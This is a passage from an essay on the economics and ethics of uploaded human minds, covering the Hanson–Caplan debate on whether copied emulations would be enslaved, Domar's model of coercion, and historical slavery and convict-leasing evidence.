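# Economic Value, Profit and the Abuse of Uploaded Minds

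## What an upload is worth, and to whom

An upload is a particular person's mind, run as software from a scan of their brain. Nobody has made one yet. If somebody does, whoever decides what the computer runs will also decide what the person on it sees, feels and remembers. Holden Karnofsky calls this "almost unlimited control" in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. He warns that if server owners are allowed to run anything they like, strangers will be able to copy and abuse other people's minds.

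How people would treat an upload depends partly on money. An upload could earn a wage, but running it would take hardware and electricity. A relative might pay to keep it comfortable, and an enemy might pay to have it hurt. People who have thought about uploads disagree about what these amounts would lead people to do, partly because "economic value" can mean any of them.

### From a brain to a file

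In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) gave an early recipe for uploading a mind. Researchers would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, well enough to predict how each one's state changes with its inputs. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run the whole assembly on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the computer responds as the original brain would have, even though nobody involved understands how the brain thinks. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new kind of machine without knowing how the program works. In later writing he calls such a mind an "em", short for emulation. The recipe could fail, because it assumes that a finite list of features determines how a person behaves. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that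 this is still a hypothesis.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the newest full survey of the field, describes how technicians chemically preserve the brain after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The source person, the human whose brain was scanned, would be dead before the upload first ran and could not check on it.

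The survey found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. In humans, researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (September 2026) describes a newer map of more than 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists soon used it to play video games, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies", because the map counts the connections between neurons but omits their exact strength and delay. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts a human emulation a few decades away, though this is a guess and AI-run research could shorten the wait.

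An upload's controller is whoever decides what it does and undergoes while running, whether or not they are its legal owner. Because the mind is a file, the controller can do to it most of what people do to files. Copying an upload means reading out its state and writing it into a second computer. The two minds are identical at first, then drift apart as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood and no training. Pausing an upload halts the computation and leaves the state in storage, so the upload would notice nothing until someone restarted it. Speeding it up means running more steps of computation per second. At a hundred times human speed, an upload would live through a year, good or bad, in under four days. Slowing it down saves money, and Karnofsky imagines temporary copies that finish a job and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, run very slowly to keep it cheap.

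Restoring an upload from a backup returns it to an earlier state, so it loses everything it has lived through since. Hanson presents backups as near-immortality for those who can afford them. An employer could also use them to keep a worker productive, as in a thought experiment by the philosophers Bradley and Saad in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). In it, a company builds Emma, a digital mind (any mind run as software) based on thousands of brain scans. She is not quite an upload, because she has no single source person. Sleep and mental decline cost the company money, so it keeps rolling Emma back to earlier, more productive states. It finds that she does many kinds of office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation.

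Theft would be a worse problem with uploads than with other software. Hanson thought that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working secretly as slaves. He noted that the torture would leave no physical evidence.

### Whether an upload can suffer

All this matters morally only if uploads can suffer. Kent explicitly assumes that emulations are conscious, and remarks that if they are not, they presumably have no ethical weight. Hanson says in *AI is Acceleration* (2026) that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious.

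The economist Bryan Caplan thinks uploads would feel nothing. In a 2016 reply to Hanson, he predicted that most ems would effectively be slaves and called this a great outcome for humans, since the ems would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". *Is It Really Conscious?*, another of his posts from that year, argues that each of us observes only our own feelings and has to infer everyone else's. The inference is risky because many things express feelings without having any, such as a diary, a film, or a video game that responds to the player. So a machine that acts as if it were in pain has not shown that it is.

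That is right, but a diary is a poor stand-in for an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose survey leaves out consciousness, also use a diary, to distinguish simulation from emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary reproduces the writer's style. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none, because it reproduces the internal causes of what the person said and did. Caplan's examples all copy the outward signs of feeling but leave out whatever produced them, which an upload is supposed to keep. This doesn't refute Caplan, because consciousness might depend on what a brain is made of as well as on how it is organised, as Kent allows. But it makes it reasonable to work on the assumption that uploads can suffer, and the rest of the argument depends on that assumption.

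### Five sums

Suppose Gerda, an insurance claims assessor, left her brain to a scanning firm, and her upload now runs on the computers of a host, a company that stores and runs uploads. The figures below are invented, and nobody knows what the real ones would be.

| Sum | Gerda's figure | What it tempts someone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Price of her work | $2,000 a month | Keep her working |
| Running cost (hardware, electricity, upkeep) | $500 a month | Slow her down or pause her |
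| Replacement cost | $50 from a backup; $300,000 for a new scan and training | Wear her out if there is a backup; look after her if there isn't |
| Fee from a client, her brother | $800 a month | Keep her content |
| What an enemy would pay to harm her | $3,000 a month, from a man whose claim she once refused | Torment her |

After running costs, Gerda's work leaves the host a surplus of $1,500 a month. That gives the host a good reason to keep her running and working, but how it treats her depends on how the treatment affects her output. The host will provide a pleasant virtual flat if it raises her sales by more than it costs, but will use threats instead if they achieve the same result more cheaply and nobody forbids them.

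A host that cares only about money has more reason to mistreat an upload that is cheap to replace. Suppose the host can make an extra $300 a month by never letting Gerda rest, but she breaks down permanently after three months. The host gains $900. If it has a backup from her first morning, replacing her costs $50, so it overworks her, restores her and starts again. Without a backup, it would have to spend $300,000 to find, scan and train somebody else, so it lets her sleep. In general, if harsh treatment brings in an extra $g$ a month for $T$ months before it ruins the upload, and a replacement costs $R$, harsh treatment is profitable whenever $gT > R$.

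For uploads, the price of the scan will usually be the wrong figure to use for $R$, because a mind that was expensive to scan can be cheap to replace. A high scan price therefore doesn't make an upload safe. Kent thinks it very plausible that scanning a brain would take far more resources than copying the resulting software, and the gap could be enormous. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at that rate the first scan would cost about $8.6 trillion, and the price would have to fall a very long way before anyone paid it. But as long as somebody kept the file, a second copy of the finished upload would cost only a file transfer and a computer to run it on.

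Gerda's brother is the client, the person who pays a host to keep an upload. His $800 covers her running cost and leaves the host $300. If there could be only one Gerda, a host free to choose would prefer the $1,500 it makes from her work. But it can keep one Gerda in the garden that her brother pays for and visits, and run another at the claims desk. A third copy, rented to the man with the grudge, would bring in $2,500 a month after running costs.

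A host that can copy an uploaded mind can serve every bidder who offers more than the running cost, whereas most valuable things go to a single buyer. When a horse is auctioned, only the highest bidder gets it, so someone who loves the horse can protect it by outbidding the slaughterhouse. The brother can't protect the upload this way, because he and the enemy aren't bidding for the same copy. A law, a contract, a lock on the file, or the fear that the brother will find out and leave might stop the host, but if he left, the host would lose only $300 a month.

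The man with the grudge may not need the host either. If he has a stolen copy and his own computer, he pays $500 in running costs for something worth $3,000 to him, regardless of what Gerda's work would sell for.

If the price of her work falls to $400, her brother stops paying and the enemy loses interest, no one has a reason to cover the $500, so the host pauses her. That might amount to her death if nobody ever starts her again, but it wouldn't hurt. An upload suffers only while somebody thinks running it is worth the cost, so their reason for paying matters a great deal.

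### Harm as a by-product and harm on purpose

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts suffering by motive. (An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that exists today.) Baumann's incidental suffering, called by-product harm from here on, is a side effect of an efficient way to get something else. The people responsible are indifferent to it, or would prefer to avoid it but won't accept a less efficient method. Factory farming is the standard example, because customers want cheap animal products and the cheapest way to supply them happens to make animals miserable. Baumann's agential suffering, or deliberate harm, is suffering that someone wants, as when a sadist enjoys inflicting pain.

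One way to tell whether someone causes suffering as a side effect or as a goal is to imagine offering them the same result, at the same price, without the suffering. The farmer would accept or be indifferent, while the sadist would refuse because suffering is the result they want.

Some cases fall between deliberate harm and by-product harm. Caplan imagines employers who tell their ems to perform at their potential or face horrible pain. An employer who carries out that threat inflicts the pain deliberately, but does it to get output, and would presumably switch to kindness if kindness produced more. This kind of harm rises and falls with profit much as by-product harm does, while harm done out of hatred need not.

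### Three claims

The most familiar fear is that profit would drive exploitation on a mass scale. Each copy costs little to make and yields a surplus, so a controller has a reason to make more for as long as the surplus lasts, even without wishing the copies ill. Hanson and Caplan have argued about how copied workers would fare. The history of slaves, hired slaves and leased convicts bears on whether a high price protects a worker, and animal farming shows what can happen when suffering accompanies cheap output. Commercial AI models are a present-day case, since companies already sell the work of systems that might have minds.

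A more hopeful claim is that clients would protect their own uploads. Someone who pays for an upload of themselves, or of a parent, will want it to be happy, and a host that mistreats it may lose the fee. But Gerda's brother protects only the copy he knows about, so any assessment of the claim must also consider scans that other people control. The short story "Lena" is about such a scan, and HeLa cells, a line of human cells that laboratories grow and share, are a partial precedent.

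The remaining claim is that malice or punishment could sustain abuse without profit. An owner with a spare computer might torment an upload for pleasure and pay the running costs as they would for a hobby. A state might make uploads serve sentences and pay for it as states now pay for prisons. In both cases the abuse could continue even if the upload's work were worth nothing, as long as someone was willing to pay for the computer.

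## Copied workers: the dispute between Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan

Gerda's host makes a profit of $1,500 a month from her work. Robin Hanson thinks competition would soon wipe out most of that profit, and with it most of the reason to force an upload to work. Bryan Caplan thinks most uploads would be slaves anyway. The two are friends who teach economics at the same university. They argued about this in a series of blog posts in the summer of 2016, after Hanson published a book about a world full of uploads, and again that October in a public debate in New York. Much of the dispute depends on whether frightened workers do better work than willing ones, an empirical question that neither of them could settle.

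### Why wages would fall

An insurer that wanted another good claims assessor could copy an uploaded one instead of waiting for a person to grow up and train. As long as an assessor's work sells for more than she costs to run, somebody can make money by starting another copy. Each new copy competes with those already running, so the price of the work falls until starting another is no longer profitable.

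Interviewed for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson listed what would be left in the wage. In symbols, his list is

$$w \approx c + \frac{t}{n} + e$$

where $c$ is the running cost, $t$ is the cost of training one upload for the job, $n$ is the number of trained copies, and $e$ is whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the same kind of job. Training hardly matters once there are many copies. If it costs $60,000 to train an assessor, ten copies have to recover $6,000 each, but 100,000 copies have to recover only 60 cents each. Gerda's work would end up selling for a little over her running cost of $500 a month.

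This needs two assumptions, which Hanson states in a book passage printed by Econlib. Enough uploads must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they must not have organised to avoid competing with one another. Willing uploads are probably easy to find, because an occupation needs only a few people who agree to be copied. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence 18* expects that some people would consent with almost no assurances about what happens to the copy, for instance egoists who don't regard the copy as themselves. Organising is harder to rule out, because if every good claims assessor were descended from the same three people, those three could fix the price of the work.

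In his own summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes uploads working most of the time for wages near subsistence, which for an upload means near its running cost. In a 2016 review, also titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and reads Hanson as hinting at 50%. An owner could take $250 a month from Gerda's wages at 50%, but only $5 at 1%.

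### Domar's condition

The link between wages and slavery comes from the economist Evsey Domar. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published 1970), Domar tried to explain why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow had conquered the Volga basin, and peasants were leaving the centre of the country for better soil. Where good land is plentiful, a landlord has to pay a hired man about as much as the man could make on his own farm, which leaves the landlord little. But if the government forbids the man to leave, the landlord can take everything the man produces beyond what he needs to survive. The Russian government needed landlords who could afford to serve as soldiers, so it gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

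Domar then asked when an owner would let slaves go. Let $P_f$ and $P_s$ be what a free worker and a slave produce, $W_f$ the free worker's wage and $W_s$ the slave's upkeep, in which Domar includes medical care and extra supervision. An owner who cares only about profit keeps the slaves unless

$$P_f - P_s > W_f - W_s$$

In words, the free worker's extra output has to be worth more than the extra cost of hiring him. Suppose that free and forced workers produce the same amount, so that the left side is zero. If $c$ is the bare running cost of an upload and $k$ is the cost of coercing it (watching it, punishing it, hiding it from the police), forced labour pays only when

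$$w - c > k$$

Hanson supplies figures in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, an undated post on his blog Overcoming Bias. If an upload costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, someone who runs a slave copy instead of hiring a free one saves $90 a year, and profits as long as coercion costs less than that. If the wage falls to $10.01, the owner can gain at most a cent a year, and almost any amount of supervision costs more. Even a billion slaves would bring in only $10 million before the cost of coercion, on a running cost of $10 billion, and a 0.1% return is little incentive to commit a serious crime.

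Domar's condition describes what owners want, which they don't always get. Labour became scarce in England after the Black Death, which should have made serfdom attractive to landlords again, but serfdom did not return. Domar conceded that his hypothesis did little to explain this. He suggested that the landlords who had lost the most peasants wanted peasants to be free to move, so that they could attract them from other landlords, and that this division kept landlords from acting together. He also noted that owners may keep slaves after slavery stops being profitable, for prestige or because a slave is more reliable than a hired man. Low wages therefore remove only one of the motives for slavery.

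### Minimum wages and hidden slaves

Many people who hear about Hanson's scenario want to regulate it with a minimum wage for uploads or a limit on how many copies anyone may make. Hanson replies that either rule would make slavery more tempting by holding wages above the cost of running an upload. If the law requires employers to pay $100 for work that costs $10 to produce, anyone with a secret computer can undercut them and keep most of the difference. Preventing people from stealing and secretly enslaving uploads might require continually inspecting every object that could contain a computer, so he thinks it would be far more robust to let wages fall until enslaving uploads was no longer profitable.

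Hanson is right that higher wages would make uploads more tempting to steal, and the same thing happens with other goods that a law makes expensive, such as cigarettes. But low wages needn't be the only remedy, because the temptation depends on the gap between the wage and the running cost, and uploads could have income other than wages. If they owned shares, or if a government paid each registered upload a dividend out of a tax on land, they would be richer and a stolen copy would earn its captor no more than before. People would, however, make copies to collect the dividend. Hanson's argument counts against raising uploads' hourly pay, but it doesn't show that they have to be poor to be safe.

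It also assumes that the captor wants to sell the work, which the man with the grudge against Gerda does not.

### Caplan's five steps

Hanson complained that Caplan had offered no argument for expecting slavery, and Caplan answered with a list of reasons, starting with a lack of sympathy for uploads. Caplan thinks most people would not see uploads as human, so the law wouldn't either. He thinks this is because empathy evolved mainly to help us cooperate with other humans. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on his blog Bet On It, he goes further and expects people to treat uploads worse than they treat other mammals, about the way they treat characters in a video game.

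He then argues that humans will at first control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. With no moral or legal barrier, the people making the copies will follow their own interest, and slavery will be one of their options.

Caplan then argues that a buyer who can choose among millions of possible workers and copy the choice without limit will choose somebody docile. In his original review for Econlib, he describes the ideal candidate as a humble workaholic with little personal life who serves an employer without complaint. Docility saves the owner money because a docile slave doesn't need to be frightened into obeying. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and scanning a docile person's brain would achieve the same result faster.

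The fourth step rests on Caplan's belief that owners' only selfish reason to treat slaves well was that they didn't know how much a slave could do. *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* gives the example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile, and who then has to kill 90% of the workforce. An owner of uploads can find out what they can do by starting a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and recording what they achieve. Every later copy has the same ability, so the owner can set a target that each can just reach and threaten horrible pain for missing it. Running fifty test copies of Gerda for a month would cost $25,000, or $2.50 for each of 10,000 working copies.

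Caplan sees no reason for this to change. The more uploads there are, the more it costs to treat them nicely, and he thinks uploads bred for docility, like farm animals, are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

If owners succeed in selecting people who serve without complaint, they have little reason to threaten them with horrible pain, as Caplan's own remark about saving the cost of torture implies. A world of very docile uploads might therefore contain a great deal of slavery but rather little terror. The threats matter most if docile people are scarce or bad at the job.

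### Would anyone want robot-like workers?

Hanson thinks docile uploads would be bad at the job. In *My Caplan Turing Test* he argues that docility would be worth putting first only if uploads rebelled often and expensively, and that such rebellions would themselves be a reason to prefer free workers. Employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative don't usually look for docility, and the most productive people he knows aren't docile.

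Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan reported that it was 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside the verdicts he thought rested on misreadings or quibbles and counted 12 disagreements out of 19. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that uploads would be so robot-like that they would never disagree with each other and would mind nothing except disappointing their masters.

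A buyer needs only one person who is both productive and docile, so pointing to productive people who aren't docile doesn't settle much. If one person in a thousand has the talent for a job, one in a thousand is docile enough, and the two traits are unrelated, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are suitable. Hanson therefore has to show that docility itself makes people worse at the work. He found some evidence for this in personality research, which associates docility with neuroticism and with less openness to new ideas, and neurotic people are on average less productive. But these are correlations across whole populations, and they leave plenty of room for exceptions. The market for slaves in the American South gives Caplan a little support. Hanson found no data there on docility itself, but buyers did pay more for slaves who came with a guarantee against running away.

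An owner may also be able to avoid relying on docility or threats by rolling a worker back to her most productive state, as Emma's company does in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment.

### Debt, complex jobs and the rarity of slavery

Hanson's main reply, *The Future of Slavery*, reviews what economists have written about slavery. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, and says an owner who holds all of them can still use them in different ways. Under full control, the owner dictates each action and threatens pain, as on a galley or in a cotton field. Under mixed control, the slave decides the details of the work, seldom suffers pain, keeps some of the earnings and may eventually buy freedom. An owner can also turn the slave into a debtor, who chooses a job and a home and pays off a loan, or can sell the rights back to the slave and the slave's friends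 for a ransom.

An owner who wants money will pick whichever arrangement earns the most. Hanson argues that full control suits simple work, but that most jobs in an economy of uploads would be complex, and that motivation and sabotage matter a lot in such jobs. He thinks debt should be good enough for them, and that slavery would add little except resentment. He allows that full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs, because such a large economy would have many kinds of work.

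Debt is a less comforting substitute than it sounds. By Hanson's own figures, about 0.3% of people alive today are slaves, and most of them are in debt bondage. Debtors escape by earning more than they need to live on. If Gerda earns only a cent more than it costs to run her, her creditor can collect only that cent, and she would die before repaying a debt for her scan and training.

Hanson also argues that slavery was rare. Even in societies that allowed it, he writes, slaves were usually a minority, about 10% in the Roman Empire and in the American South. The figure for the South is far too low, as the economist Bradley Hansen pointed out within days. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) gives a range from at least 25% of the population in Tennessee to as much as 57% in South Carolina. It also disputes one of Hanson's explanations for why Southern owners didn't convert their slaves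 into debtors, which is that credit markets failed. Historians have described well-developed credit markets in the South, which helped people buy slaves. That leaves Hanson's other explanation, which he had already called more plausible, that full control was especially productive on plantations.

Even with the right percentages, the rarity of slavery in history would be weak evidence about uploads. Hanson explains that most slaves were captured in wars, and that slave populations usually dwindled unless another war replenished them. Capturing, moving or raising a slave was expensive. Hanson himself says that this limit disappears with uploads. If slavery were legal and somebody enslaved one productive upload, copies of it could fill every slave job in the economy. The number of slaves would then depend only on how many jobs slaves do better or more cheaply than free workers, which we can't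 learn from a count of Roman slaves.

He also lists modern trends that work against slavery, such as stronger states, fewer wars, better credit and more complex jobs, and he expects many of them to continue among uploads. He could think of only two that favour slavery, easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape. Both would be far stronger for uploads than for any human in history, since the controller can read the worker's every action from the machine and the worker has no body in which to run away.

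### Stalin's scientists

Caplan's best-known example is the Soviet atomic bomb. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't leave and feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb in good time, and they succeeded quickly. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the slaves of Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for high productivity. He added that, in the large literature on motivating workers, threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. He thought uploads were better compared with the few hundred most productive people in the world, whom nobody motivates with torture.

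Caplan replied that this literature is about people who are free to quit. An employer who hurts free workers loses them, so the rarity of pain in modern offices shows only that it doesn't work on people who can walk out. He agreed that output in the camps was low, but said they existed to crush enemies of the regime, not to maximize output.

Caplan is right that data on employees who are free to resign can't show how well threats would work on uploads that cannot. But his example of the Soviet bomb project is weak. It is a single case, the scientists had American bomb designs from Soviet spies, and the state lavishly rewarded success as well as threatening to punish failure, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from fear. Evidence about people who did complicated work and could not quit would help.

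### Pain and careful work

The economist Stefano Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes effort-intensive work, such as hauling or digging, from care-intensive work. A worker who tries harder at the first kind gets more done, while haste or clumsiness spoils the second. Fear makes people try harder, but it also makes them anxious, and so careless. A slave owner would therefore get better results by using pain and close supervision for effort-intensive work and ordinary rewards for care-intensive work.

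Fenoaltea argues that owners in antiquity and in the New World did roughly this. At the silver mines of Potosí in the late colonial period, the unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, owners freed many of their slave miners. This fits the argument because these miners were extracting precious metal from loose deposits, a job that called for care. None of these slaves could resign, so Caplan's objection to the modern literature doesn't apply to this evidence. Hanson expects most uploads to do desk jobs such as engineering and finance, and most of that work needs care.

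Another explanation for the same pattern favours Caplan. In *Slavery and Freedom*, the legal economist Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci argues that when a master can easily tell whether a slave has worked hard, threats cost him much less than rewards. The slave complies, so the master never has to carry out the threat, whereas he would have to pay a reward every time. When effort is hard to observe, the master punishes some slaves who did work, and he has to threaten something worse to make up for these errors. Heavy and frequent punishment ruins slaves, which is expensive if he paid a lot to buy or train them. Masters therefore turn to rewards when they can't judge the work well and have a large investment to protect. *Slavery and Information* (2013), the published version, reports that slaves in hard-to-monitor jobs had better chances of being freed, both in Rome and in the Atlantic world. Caplan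 similarly thinks artisans and city slaves got better treatment because their owners didn't know what they could produce.

Uploading would weaken both of Dari-Mattiacci's reasons for kindness. The owner could learn what to expect from Caplan's test copies, and a backup would protect the investment no matter how badly the punishment went. On Fenoaltea's account, neither would help the owner much, because a terrified engineer makes mistakes even when the owner knows exactly how good she is.

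The two accounts are hard to test against history, because most jobs that needed care were also hard to judge. Uploads would make the test easier, since their work could need care and still be easy to judge. Claims assessment takes care, but an owner who has run fifty copies through the same thousand claims knows very well how many a copy can get right. Fenoaltea's reasoning therefore suggests treating Gerda gently, while Dari-Mattiacci's suggests threatening her.

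Test copies are also limited, because they only work for jobs that repeat. Nobody can say how long a new proof or engine design should take, and the only way to check is to give several copies the same problem and compare them, which at least doubles the running cost. Nobody can afford that for long in a market where the margin is a few percent. Hanson's case is therefore strongest for original work and most doubtful for routine office work.

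### When a cent is enough

The sum that protected uploads earlier assumed that free and forced workers produce the same. Domar himself assumed that free workers produce more. Putting both outputs back in, forced labour pays whenever

$$(P_s - P_f) + (w - c) > k$$

Suppose the upload that costs $10 a year and earns $10.01 also costs 50 cents a year to coerce. If fear doesn't change output, the owner loses 49 cents a year on each slave. If fear raises output by a tenth, the slave produces about a dollar more and the owner gains about 51 cents, so low wages no longer remove the motive to enslave.

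Slaveholders may even make things worse for everybody else. If fear raises a slave's output to 1.1 times a free upload's, the owner spends $10.50 for it, or about $9.55 for the work a free upload does in a year. Competition among owners could push the price of that work down to $9.55. A free upload costs $10 to run, so it would have to be paid more than the market price or stop running. But fear could equally lower output by a tenth. The same work would then cost the owner $11.67, and the slaveholders would go out of business. Because wages are so close to the cost of running an upload, even a small effect of fear on output could determine whether free uploads or slaveholders are driven out of the market.

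Hanson concedes that the effect was probably positive on plantations, where he says slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain. Dari-Mattiacci cites economic historians who put the advantage of slave labour over free labour in the South at up to 70%, though others dispute that figure. So Domar's condition, if taken as a guarantee that poverty brings freedom, would have failed in at least one large and profitable industry.

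The cost of coercion is also less of an obstacle than the one-cent example suggests. A commenter under *The Future of Slavery* points out that an owner could raise one upload in a brutally punishing environment and then copy it. Each copy would remember the punishment and expect more, so the owner would only have to pretend that more was coming. Breaking a human slave cost money every time, but an owner of uploads would pay once and could sell the broken mind. If breaking it cost a million dollars and a million copies each worked for a year, the cost would be a dollar a copy, which is still too much when the surplus is a cent. With more than a hundred million copies, it would fall below a cent.

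A commenter under the post objects that when margins are this thin, small obstacles also matter a lot. If work by slaves costs $100 and work by free uploads costs $101, many buyers will pay the extra dollar, and a small legal risk would deter most of the rest. That is plausible while coercion saves only a percent or so, but such obstacles would not deter an owner whose slaves produced 70% more.

### The option to leave

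Domar's reasoning suggests that scarce workers are at risk of slavery and plentiful ones are fairly safe. The English peasants after the Black Death don't fit this pattern. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that accommodates both the pattern and the exception.

In the model, an employer offers a worker a contract and decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusal worse, such as guards, confiscated papers or friendly judges. A worker who refuses gets $\bar{u} - g$, where $\bar{u}$ is what life elsewhere is worth and $g$ is the harm the employer does before the worker gets away. The employer can't pay for effort directly, so pays for success instead. Workers who try harder succeed more often, so an employer who wants more effort has to pay more often and gains more from using force to keep the payments down. Coercion and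 effort therefore rise together. A worker with poor alternatives works harder under more coercion, and any coercion reduces the combined welfare of workers and employers.

When workers are scarce, their output sells for more, so employers coerce them more, as in Domar's Russia. But scarce workers also have better places to run to, such as the growing towns of medieval Europe, which reduces coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that scarcity increases coercion only if it raises the price of output by more than it raises the value of the workers' alternatives.

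Copying makes workers plentiful, so both effects run in reverse. The price of an upload's work falls, which weakens the motive to coerce it. The wage it could earn from a rival employer also falls, which makes it easier to coerce. For a free upload looking for a job, the model doesn't determine in general which effect is larger. A stolen copy on a private computer has no rival employer to go to, so cheap labour can't worsen its alternatives, and a falling price makes it less worth exploiting, as Hanson says. But such a copy starts from the worst possible position, because it can't leave at all. The "guns" in its case are a machine with no network connection.

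Uploads would also lose a protection that human workers have had. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to an employer who coerces them, which the two economists offer as one reason coercion is rare in jobs that need such skills. But an upload could learn those skills willingly, as a free employee with good prospects, and anyone who later copied her file would get the skills too.

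### Free and poor

Even if Hanson is right on every point, fear spoils the work, and nobody bothers to own uploads, the uploads could still be poor. Domar described how slavery ends in a crowded country with no new land or technology. Workers are so numerous that owning them is pointless, and "they become free provided they stay poor". His example was Western Europe around 1300, where serfdom was in decline. In England at that time, growing numbers of men had no land, and many tenants had plots that were too small.

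Hanson expects poor uploads to do much better than that. In the passage Caplan quotes in his review, Hanson writes that they need not suffer hunger, sickness or grime, that they enjoy excellent entertainment in their leisure time, and that they could retire comfortably when they can no longer compete. Much of this is believable, because a beautiful virtual house costs very little compared with running the mind that lives in it.

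Time off, however, is expensive, because a resting upload uses the same hardware as a working one. Hanson told io9 that an upload that works eight hours and rests for sixteen costs three times as much per hour of work as a copy that starts fresh, works for eight hours and then ends. Gerda's $500 a month comes to about 69 cents an hour. If she works eight hours a day, she has to earn $2.08 an hour to cover it. A rival who runs eight-hour copies can charge 70 cents an hour. At that price Gerda would earn $168 a month, which would pay for the house but not for her time off. Hanson therefore expects most working uploads to be short-lived copies, though like Karnofsky he thinks they could retire to a slow, cheap life instead of ending. At a thousandth of human speed, a retired Gerda would cost 50 cents a month.

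Nobody knows whether such a working life would be pleasant. In a passage that Qualia Computing reprinted in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that we seldom put forth our full effort, and that it is sometimes painful when we do. He pictures a runner on a steep treadmill whose next break, 49 years away, will also be her death. Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome but says we can't rule it out, and he grants that uploads could at least be spared injury and disease. Competition would fill the world with cheerful workers if cheerfulness turned out to be the most productive state of mind. If misery were the most productive, even free uploads might have to accept it to pay for their own electricity, so freeing them would not end this by-product harm.

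## Slaves, hired slaves and leased convicts: does a high price protect?

If wages fall as far as Hanson expects, most uploads will be worth very little to an owner, though a few might still be worth a great deal. Slaveholders used to argue that a high price keeps a worker safe, since nobody sensible ruins expensive property. In Gerda's example, harsh treatment pays when $gT > R$, where $g$ is the extra monthly takings, $T$ is the number of months until she breaks, and $R$ is the cost of replacing her. A large enough $R$ should therefore make her host careful. Slavery and convict leasing are a rough test of this, because the cost of replacing a forced worker ranged from almost nothing to well over a thousand dollars.

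### The man who hired Lydia

In 1828 John Mann of Chowan County, North Carolina, hired an enslaved woman named Lydia for a year. Her owner, Elizabeth Jones, was an orphan and a minor, and according to ANCHOR, a website on North Carolina history, a guardian had hired Lydia out on Jones's behalf. When Mann began punishing Lydia for a small offence, she ran off. He called on her to stop, and when she didn't, he shot and wounded her. The trial judge told the jury that a man who had only hired a slave could be guilty of punishing her too cruelly. The jury convicted Mann of battery, and the court fined him five dollars.

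The state's supreme court threw out the conviction in *State v. Mann* (1829). Judge Thomas Ruffin held that a hirer has the same power over a slave as the owner for as long as the hire lasts, because both want the slave's services. He called the principle harsh and said he had no choice. He thought slaves had other protections, such as a few statutes, the disapproval of neighbours, and "that all-powerful motive, the private interest of the owner".

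But Mann did not own Lydia. A year's hire commonly cost between 10% and 15% of a slave's price, so a hirer who killed a slave halfway through the year lost perhaps 6% as much as the owner did. Ruffin did let Jones sue under the law of bailment, which covers property left in somebody else's hands, for any injury that permanently lowered Lydia's value. That would discourage a hirer from crippling a slave, provided an orphan's guardian was willing to go to court, but it gave him no reason to avoid hurting her in ways that healed.

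Lydia's value as property gave her owner a financial reason to keep her alive, but it also gave the court a reason to deny her legal protection. Ruffin wrote that the master's full power was "essential to the value of slaves as property", presumably because a slave who could appeal to a court would be harder to command and would therefore sell for less.

### Who gets the dangerous work

Frederick Law Olmsted, a journalist who toured the South in the 1850s, collected remarks that support the slaveholders' argument. In *A Journey in the Seaboard Slave States* he describes a Virginia planter who had hired a gang of Irishmen to drain his land. When Olmsted asked why he didn't use his own slaves, the planter replied that the work was dangerous and a slave's life was too valuable to risk. On the Alabama River, Olmsted watched slaves slide cotton bales down a bluff to Irish deckhands at the bottom.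 The boat's mate explained that the slaves were worth too much to be put down there, but if an Irishman broke his back, nobody lost anything.

Neither man was trying to sound kind, which makes the remarks more believable, but they are anecdotes, and other planters did risk their slaves. *Levees, Slavery, and Maintenance*, published in Technology's Stories, describes gangs of slaves along the Mississippi doing the hard and dangerous work of hauling clay, clearing ditches and felling trees to maintain the levees.

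The Virginia planter also left the drainage as dangerous as before, and paid to have it done by men whose deaths would cost him nothing. Owners of uploads could do likewise. A host with one irreplaceable engineer and ten thousand copies of Gerda would give a copy of Gerda the job of watching footage of torture for an online platform.

### Sugar, before and after 1807

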